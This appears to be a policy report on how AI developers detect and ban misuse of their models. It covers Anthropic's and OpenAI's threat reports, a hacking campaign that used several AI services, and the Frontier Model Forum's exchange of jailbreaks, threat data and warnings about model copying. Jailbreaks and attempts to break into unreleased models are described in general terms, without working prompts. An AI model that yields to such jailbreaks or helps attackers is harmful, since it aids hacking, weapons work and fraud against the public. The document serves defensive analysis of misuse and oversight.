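The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Europe should enforce this law vigorously before adding new ones. That makes sense for Grok because it was part of X. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the Act can't regulate nudify apps outside the services it covers, so the new ban fills a gap for those apps.

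On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, even though xAI made Grok and owned X. Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on features such as user interaction, search and pornographic content, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The Act could therefore cover a request made publicly on X but not the same request made in a separate app.

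Shultz and colleagues would also give legal duties to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. An offshore nudify site can ignore a European fine, but it still needs a way to reach customers and take their money. These businesses would face the classifier's problem with less information than a provider has about what a tool produces, and some would probably cut off lawful services to be safe. The duties could reasonably start with apps that openly advertise undressing people, where wrong refusals should be rare.

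## Misuse that is spread over several AI services

Grok's sexualised images all came from one company's tool and appeared publicly on X, so outsiders could estimate the total from a sample. Making such an estimate is harder when an operator plans with one company's model, makes pictures with another's and runs a third on their own computer.

### From a flagged account to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of misuse from its detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if there is enough evidence, who the user is. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and shares some of those findings with governments, partners or the public.

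Anthropic learned of the cases in its September 2026 report in different ways. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped the company off about an account that wrote pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own systems found an account behind a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform managed about a thousand fake social media profiles. A social network usually notices such an operation after its posts are circulating, but an AI developer may notice it while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting.

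A single account may be only part of an operation, so investigators look for links. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent of each other. Anthropic traced them to one account because the company's prompts to Claude all demanded the same rigid output format and the sites shared their hosting. In two Chinese surveillance cases, the operators used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. That is weak evidence of a link by itself, because many unrelated customers can share an exit point. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which is blocked in Iran, but revealed who they were by naming their own institutions in their conversations with it.

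Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's ten-day investigation of a largely automated hacking campaign, during which the company not only banned accounts as it identified them but also notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Bans work less well when the attacker is using someone else's account. Software connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic found that one French-speaking hacktivist had run a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. In such a case, the malicious requests are logged under the victim's account, and closing it would cut off a legitimate business.

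Sometimes even the user doesn't know which company holds the logs of their requests. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic had no record of those requests, although the customers thought they were using Claude.

### Who saw what in the FortiGate campaign

On 20 February 2026, Amazon reported a hacking campaign that had relied on several AI services, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026). The campaign targeted FortiGate firewalls, Fortinet devices that control traffic in and out of an organisation's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that it compromised more than 600 devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's researchers believe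 the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with modest skills, probably seeking money.

The attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, one as the main assistant for planning and writing software, and another for extra help inside particular victims' networks.

AWS did not name the providers. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* (2026) identifies two of the models as Claude and DeepSeek, citing a separate investigation by security researchers called Cyber and Ramen. They found 1,402 files on the attacker's server, including folders labelled "claude" that held prompts and answers. They also found signs of DeepSeek and other commercial services in the server's logs. The researchers counted more than 2,500 systems in over 100 countries that the attacker had scanned but not necessarily breached.

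Prompt histories are good evidence that the attacker used Claude. The identity of the other provider is less certain. DeepSeek's models have open weights and many companies host copies of them, so a reference to DeepSeek in a log doesn't prove that DeepSeek itself received the requests.

Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek appears to have said publicly what its systems recorded, so the rows on the AI providers, the server host and the victims are inferences from what the attacker did.

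| Party | What it could see | What it probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI provider | The account, and requests for plans and software | Requests to the other provider |
| Additional AI provider | The account, and requests for help with particular networks | Most of the preparation, and the scale of the campaign |
| Company hosting the attacker's server | The customer's account and the server's traffic | The AI providers' account records |
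| AWS as a cloud provider | No sign of the campaign on its own infrastructure | The attack itself, which ran elsewhere |
| Amazon's threat researchers | Plans, code and victims' data on the attacker's server | The AI providers' account records |
| Each victim | Activity on its own devices and network | The use of AI, and the other victims |

At one point the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with login details, and asked for a plan to reach more of the victim's systems. The company running the model had enough information to investigate and perhaps warn the victim during the attack, but it is not publicly known whether the company noticed.

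Amazon had an unusually full view because its researchers, in their routine work, came across a server where the attacker had left the files unencrypted and open to anyone. Other investigations can't count on attackers making this mistake. If this attacker had been more careful, the evidence would have stayed divided among the AI providers, the hosting company and hundreds of victims.

AWS passed technical details to partners and believes this made the attacker less effective, though it gave no measure of the effect. It also found that the attacker mostly gave up on well-protected networks and moved on to easier ones. Ordinary network security therefore worked whichever model the attacker was using, which supports the sceptics who would rather strengthen defences outside the AI companies.

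### Words from one model, pictures from another

When someone divides harmful work between AI services, the part each developer sees can look harmless. Sometimes people divide the work just because one model can't do all of it.

One person in northern Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found that the operator used software to request content from Claude in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 picture descriptions. The total was at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture descriptions. Claude doesn't generate images, so the operator probably entered the descriptions into other companies' models.

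An image company that supplied the operation's pictures would have received requests for news pictures without the false stories they were meant to illustrate. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok carried videos that matched the operation's output, but Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published them. Anthropic had the clearest evidence of intent because the operator had described the stories to Claude as fake news.

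In February 2025, OpenAI reported on two operations, apparently of Chinese origin, whose operators had used, or tried to use, its models and those of another American laboratory. One of the operations seemed to involve surveillance. A year later, OpenAI still gave no figure for how often operators combined models. A developer could hardly calculate one from its own logs, because operators have no reason to mention the other services they use.

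### What a ban achieves

A ban can fail even within the company that imposed it. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user from ChatGPT. In February 2026, that user, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for referring a case to the police.

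OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it missed a second account belonging to the attacker. The company discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police. The ban therefore did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary did not say when the attacker had opened the second account or what it contained, so the case does not show that the account played any part in the attack.

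OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referrals, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the original account if it discovered that account today. Looser criteria also mean more mistaken reports. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning serious violence, and that its reviewers catch 90 of them but wrongly flag one in every 10,000 other users. The police would receive 90 correct referrals and about 10,000 mistaken ones. Many of those wrongly reported might be in distress or writing fiction.

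Professional operators also return. OpenAI had already reported in October 2024 on the Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video tools. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned a new set of the operation's accounts a year later. The operation seemed to be the work of a marketing company. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts to open new ones.

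There is much less public evidence of operators moving from one developer's service to another's. The best example is a case from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and Anthropic investigated and found a Claude account producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous comments by ordinary Kenyans. Even if this was the same operator, it is unclear whether they turned to Claude because of a ban or had used both services from the start.

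In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering. But the finished platform runs on the agency's own premises with a local model, so the ban did not affect its use.

A company can easily overestimate what its bans achieve. For example, it might ban 100 people, of whom 40 return under new names, 25 move to another service or a local model, and 35 give up. If it recognises ten of those who return, the company will have no record of the other 90 coming back, although only 35 of them have stopped.

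### The case for banning people who may return

Bans can still reduce misuse if most people return, because each new account takes time and money to set up. Let *D* be the average number of days before a company closes a misuser's account, and *r* the chance that the person then opens another. If every later account lasts as long on average, the expected total time with a working account is

*D* / (1 − *r*).

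If *D* is 10 days and *r* is 80%, the total is 50 days. Either closing accounts in five days or lowering the chance of a return to 60% would halve the total to 25 days. Without any bans, the person could continue indefinitely. The formula also covers people who move to another service, if that service closes accounts just as quickly. It does not hold if someone moves to a provider that never bans anyone, or to a model on their own computer.

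Criminals put some effort into getting access to leading models. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access keys and a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Buying access from criminals is also risky, because sellers of supposedly cheap Claude access stole their customers' login details. But a stolen key costs the thief little to use, because its owner pays for the computing.

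The developers can also point to operations that a single company caught early. Anthropic banned the operator of a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf while the system was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the later stages had been used against real people. LKM's fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified had attracted little attention when it closed the account.

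It is unclear how much the bans contributed to that, because the operations may have failed for other reasons. Anthropic itself observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which went ahead without ChatGPT, drew little interest. OpenAI found that the campaign's videos had single-digit view counts and that its most popular picture on one art site had been viewed 108 times.

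The hacking cases are clearer, though some of the bans came late. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude in a series of thefts, including one of more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims and authorities. These steps could limit further damage but not recover the data already stolen.

In June 2025, OpenAI gave another reason to investigate even when the culprit may come back. It argued that every operation it disrupts teaches it how people try to abuse its models, which helps it improve its defences. The company added that it is only one part of a larger system. Its findings can therefore help others, and their findings can help OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then sent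 further information to other companies and the authorities.

Published reports also help people outside such private contacts. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's websites and the matching X accounts so that other companies could look for them. In July 2026, Microsoft described a data theft method that relied on hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report added that an apparently Russian espionage operation had used the method and automated much of its work with Claude.

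But these reports come out slowly. Anthropic's September report covered activity that the company had disrupted as far back as December. Operators can also read the reports and learn how they were detected. For urgent warnings, developers need direct contacts or a formal exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

### Counting the operations that nobody caught

Threat reports cover only detected misuse, and only the cases chosen for publication. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. Its study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse leaves out anyone who evaded both its automated safeguards and its investigations. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or both.

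Two developers could estimate how much they miss by comparing their cases. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one company detects *a* operations that used both companies' services, the other detects *b*, and *m* operations are on both lists. The estimated total is

*ab* / *m*.

If one company detected 40 operations and the other 30, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. Together they would have found 58 and missed about 42.

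This estimate works only if detection by one company doesn't make detection by the other more likely. Each company would have to leave out cases that began with a tip from the other, as the Kenyan one did. Careless operators are also easier for both companies to catch, which increases the overlap, so the true number of missed operations would be higher than 42.

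## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of threat information

OpenAI warned Anthropic directly about the repeat offenders in Kenya. The Frontier Model Forum also runs a standing arrangement for the largest American developers to share warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit in 2023 to work on the safety of "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

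The Forum is small, and its members control it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025. Each of the six members has one employee on the board. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute.

### What the members agreed to share

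In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers unique to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
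| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate a frontier model without permission | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a model to answer something its developer meant it to refuse.

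"Threats" here means threats to the models, not every threat from the people who use them. The term clearly covers a hacker who breaks into a developer's servers, but probably not a fraudster who pays for an account and asks for a persuasive email.

The exchange started informally before the companies signed the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other members. The agreement added legal protections and a defined scope, which the companies' experts and lawyers took about a year to work out.

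### How a jailbreak reaches the other members

Suppose that a tester at one member company finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. The published rules suggest this route:

1. The company decides whether to share the finding. Because the agreement is voluntary, it may keep the jailbreak to itself.
2. It checks that the finding is in scope. This one is, but a trick that only makes a chatbot swear probably would not be.
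3. It passes the details to other members through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum tries to reach the teams that build the defences.
4. Each recipient can test its own models. It can then train them to refuse, adjust its classifiers or search its logs for earlier attempts.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety and security. For example, a recipient may check its own systems for a weakness that another company has reported. The list does not include probing a competitor's systems or using the information to make a product more attractive in general. Without such limits, a company would have good reason to keep its flaws secret.

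The Forum has not published any deadline for these steps, or any requirement that members fix the flaw or tell the finder what happened, so a member could receive the warning and do nothing.

Members can gain a lot of time if they act on each other's warnings. Suppose each of six companies would take 60 days on average to discover a jailbreak alone, with the same chance of finding it each day. If their discoveries are independent, the first company finds it after 10 days on average (60 ÷ 6). If passing on the warning and fixing the models takes another five days, all six are protected after about 15 days, compared with the roughly two months each would average alone.

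The exchange saves less time if the companies tend to find the same flaws simultaneously. A model whose developer is outside the exchange still stays open to the jailbreak for the full two months, and attackers may switch to it in the meantime.

### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to prepare guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

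This guidance could matter as much as the warnings, because companies with equally good classifiers can set different thresholds. Shared test questions would at least show them where they disagree, although each would still set its own policy.

In May, the Forum's brief separated information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
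|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a serious event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who receives information | Other companies, researchers, governments | Usually a public authority | The developer's own teams and anyone they need |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

A developer that discovers an attacker using a jailbreak has to stop the attack, may have to report it to an authority, and can warn other developers. The brief cautions against rules that automatically require a company to report an attack if it shares a warning about it, because companies would then share less. It also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and minor incidents.

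This distinction makes sense, but it also suits the Forum's members. The more incidents count as minor, the more evidence stays in a private channel that regulators and the public cannot inspect.

The brief calls the first-year results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but describes none of these improvements. Neither the brief nor the February update gives the number of warnings, the share that led to a fix, or how long fixes took. As of the end of July, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no later report on the exchange.

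Secrecy about the jailbreaks themselves is necessary, but secrecy about aggregate figures is much harder to justify. Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category and the median number of days members took to fix a flaw. Outsiders currently know that the channel works technically, but not how often members use it.

### Cooperation against model copying

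The best-known use of the exchange concerns a threat to the developers' own business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter when it reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models.

In distillation, someone sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is called "adversarial" when an outsider does it on a large scale against the developer's terms of service.

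Someone who tries to copy AI models by questioning them can spread the questions over many accounts at several companies, and to each company those accounts can look like ordinary customers. If the companies compare the patterns they see, they have a better chance of recognising a single operation. Comparing patterns can also help them detect an influence campaign that takes its text from one company's model and its pictures from another's.

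The Forum presents copying models as a safety problem. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director argues that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). If the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can use those abilities without a company watching. The Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, makes the same point.

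That danger is real, but the three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even without it, because a rival that copies their models can undercut them. This raises the question of whether developers share threat information most readily when they stand to lose money themselves.

The public evidence partly supports that suspicion. Cooperation against copying became public only six weeks after the Forum's brief on the subject, whereas the original agreement took a year to negotiate. However, the later effort could use an existing channel, and it may have begun before the brief appeared. The companies also shared jailbreaks, which can help a competitor improve its product. And OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned political manipulation, which posed little commercial risk to Anthropic.

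Commercial interest therefore probably explains the effort against copying better than it explains the exchange as a whole. Even sharing jailbreaks is partly self-interested, because a disaster at one company could bring stricter rules for all. The number of warnings exchanged in each category would settle much of the question. If members had exchanged 5,000 warnings about copying and ten about biological weapons, the sceptics would have a strong case, although copying may be much more common.

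### The misuse and the companies outside the exchange

The agreement concentrates on severe risks to national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most of the misuse in developers' threat reports is more ordinary. The Forum has not published a ruling on cases like those below, but its categories suggest how it would treat them:

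| Misuse | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak that yields help with a biological weapon | In scope |
| Large-scale copying of a member's model | In scope |
| Hacking with help from AI | In scope if it counts as an advanced cyber threat |
| Fraud | Out of scope |
| Sexualised images of real people | Out of scope |
| Most influence campaigns | Out of scope |

If a fraudster discovers a jailbreak that would also unlock instructions for a weapon, members can share the jailbreak, but they would have less reason under the agreement to share anything about the fraud.

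The Forum defends the narrow scope in its May brief, warning that a vague mandate can swamp recipients with irrelevant information while the people who need a warning never get it. This is persuasive for biological weapons, where a small team needs a few precise warnings. For fraud, the same concern supports a separate exchange rather than no exchange, since a busy service may find thousands of suspected scammers a day and mixing those alerts with the others would help nobody.

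The exchange also leaves out many developers. In June 2026 the Forum still had the same six members. They did not include xAI, the French developer Mistral, or image and video companies such as Midjourney and Runway. Also absent were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which make many of the leading open-weight models. Investigators named Claude and DeepSeek in the FortiGate hacking campaign, but the Forum's exchange would have included only Claude's developer, Anthropic.

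The entry rules contribute to this gap. Members must have a record of safety work, which protects the secrets they share but tends to keep out the companies with the weakest safeguards, the ones displaced users are most likely to choose. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing threat information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Including Chinese companies would be awkward while American members are using the same channel to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

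Even universal membership would not protect the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### What older exchanges share

Social networks and file-hosting services have pooled information about child abuse and terrorism for years, mainly by tracking either files or accounts.

Some organisations keep lists of hashes of known illegal or violent material. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists for child sexual abuse images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism keeps one for terrorist content. A participating service calculates the hash of each upload and compares it with the list. Services can therefore recognise a file without sending it to each other.

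Many of these lists use perceptual hashes, the kind of fingerprint that can also recover lost Content Credentials. Suppose a hash has 64 bits and two pictures match if their hashes differ in at most 10. A compressed copy may differ in three or four bits and still match. An unrelated picture differs in about 32 on average. If its bits are effectively random, it has about a one in 100 million chance of matching a particular entry.

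A newly generated picture counts as unrelated even if it shows the same kind of abuse, because its pixels are arranged differently and nobody has put its hash on a list. Raising the limit from 10 bits to about 32 would not help, because roughly half of all innocent pictures would then match each entry.

Hash lists can still slow the spread of AI-made images after someone reports them. If people post a picture five times and its hash goes on the list after the first posting, participating services can stop at most the other four. They stop none of the postings if a tool makes a new picture for each one, as Grok did.

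Lantern takes the other approach. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, launched the programme in November 2023. When a company finds an account that breaks its rules on child exploitation, it can share signals such as an email address or a username. Other participants search for them on their own services and investigate any matches.

| Exchange | What members share | Can it help with newly generated content? | How offenders can avoid it |
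|---|---|---|---|
| Hash lists | Fingerprints of known files | Only after someone lists the new file | Make or use a different file |
| Lantern | Signals about accounts | Yes, if the account matches | Use new account details |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Yes, if a fix stops the model from producing it | Use a developer that has not fixed the flaw |

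The AI developers' exchange is unusual because one warning can stop many people at once. Repairing a jailbreak affects everyone who would have used it, not just one user, as closing an account does. But most of the people in developers' threat reports, such as scammers and propagandists, often need no jailbreak, and the Forum has no published equivalent of Lantern for them.

Lantern and the terrorism exchange also regularly publish figures on their activity, even though they handle extremely sensitive material. This weakens any argument that the Forum could not publish similar figures.

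### Competition law, privacy, wrongful bans and leaks

Rivals who exchange information risk breaking competition law, particularly if they agree to refuse the same customer. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements comply with US antitrust law, and a narrow scope makes compliance easier. A company that receives a warning about a flaw must also decide for itself how to respond, which looks much less like collusion than a joint decision to ban someone.

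Meserole nevertheless asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export control law allow companies to share, especially about distillation. The emphasis on distillation is understandable, because a company accused of copying may be both a security risk and a competitor that the members would like to keep out of the market.

According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the government. The law expired in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure over online speech.

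Thirty-five industry groups have urged Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Experience since the protections first expired suggests their worries are justified but perhaps a little overstated. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much. The uncertainty may, however, have discouraged new organisations from joining. It could also make it harder to bring more AI developers into the Forum's exchange, though it may not stop the six companies that already cooperate.

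The law also predates modern AI models. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would like Congress to add distillation attacks. A jailbreak that produces malware fits the idea of a cyber threat fairly well, but one that produces advice on growing a virus fits less clearly.

Sharing information about jailbreaks raises fewer privacy problems than sharing information about accounts. A developer can usually describe a flaw without revealing who found it or what else that person asked. But to help another company recognise a user, it may have to share an email address, payment details or parts of a conversation, which can include details about the user's health, work or family. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only the details needed for a match and deleting them after a fixed period. The Forum's threat category can include information about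 possible attackers, but its publications do not explain how members handle personal data.

Errors become more serious when developers share them. Suppose that 100 million people each use six AI services, and that each service wrongly bans one in 10,000 of them. About 60,000 people would lose access to at least one service, nearly all of them to exactly one. If every service automatically copied the others' bans, the same 60,000 would lose access to all six.

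A better rule is to treat another company's signal as a reason to investigate. If each of the other five services reviewed the case and repeated the mistake only 10% of the time, a wrongly banned person would lose access to an average of 0.5 other services instead of all five. The Tech Coalition takes this approach with Lantern, treating signals as clues rather than proof of abuse. People also need a way to appeal, and a company that reverses a ban should have to tell everyone who received the original warning.

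Independent review takes time, and a dangerous user may exploit the delay. For a suspected terrorist attack, a company could restrict an account immediately and review the case within hours. If the user is only suspected of spamming, waiting a few days is unlikely to do more harm than wrongly cutting off someone who relies on the service for work.

Leaks are the most awkward problem in expanding an exchange. A collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker, and each new member adds another place to steal it from. If each member had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six members and 18% with twenty.

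The Forum can limit the damage by giving newer participants test results or finished defences instead of the jailbreaks themselves. It plans to share tools that are too sensitive for public release. But a defence that works for one company's model may not work for another's, and a developer often needs the original attack to test its own fix. Sharing a jailbreak with outsiders only after the members have fixed it would be a reasonable compromise, although it would leave those outsiders exposed for longer.

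### Government centres and one-way reports

A public body could include companies that the Forum leaves out. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Existing ISACs let companies in the same industry, such as banking or health care, share warnings about attacks. The AI centre would be the first not tied to a specific industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would serve operators of critical infrastructure in all industries.

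Progress on the centre has been slow. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

Some organisations doubted that a new centre was the best idea. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argued for using the existing network in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones. IT-ISAC and the organisation Meserole leads already run such channels, so both have a stake in this advice, but the slow start in Washington supports it.

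In July 2026 the US government set up a separate group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open models, who are mostly absent from the Forum's exchange. It can help a hospital repair its software before an attacker exploits a flaw, but its stated purpose does not include telling one AI developer about a user whom another has banned.

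Companies may also hesitate to speak openly to the government. The Department of Homeland Security has a new council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but its charter lacks the liability protections of the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. CISA, which has long worked with infrastructure operators, was not part of the White House's AI task force when the group began work. Experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said the group could struggle without CISA.

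Reports of serious incidents are unlikely to fill the gap by themselves. According to the Forum's May brief, they typically go only from the company to an authority. The authority may learn that a jailbreak led to a dangerous incident while other developers, whose models may have the same flaw, hear nothing. Police referrals have the same limitation, since OpenAI does not warn Anthropic or Google by reporting a violent user to the police.

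An authority could send out an anonymous technical warning after each serious report. The authority would have to remove trade secrets and personal details and give the affected developer time to repair its model. It would also need staff who can judge which other models are at risk. The brief is right that a duty to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

American officials are still discussing what developers should report. On 12 November, the AI task force considered standards for safety incidents and for sharing cybersecurity information but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

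Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly plan a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for reporting incidents. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Its enforcement powers are still undecided. To help other developers, the body would need a rule for sharing the lessons of each report, including with companies that are not members.
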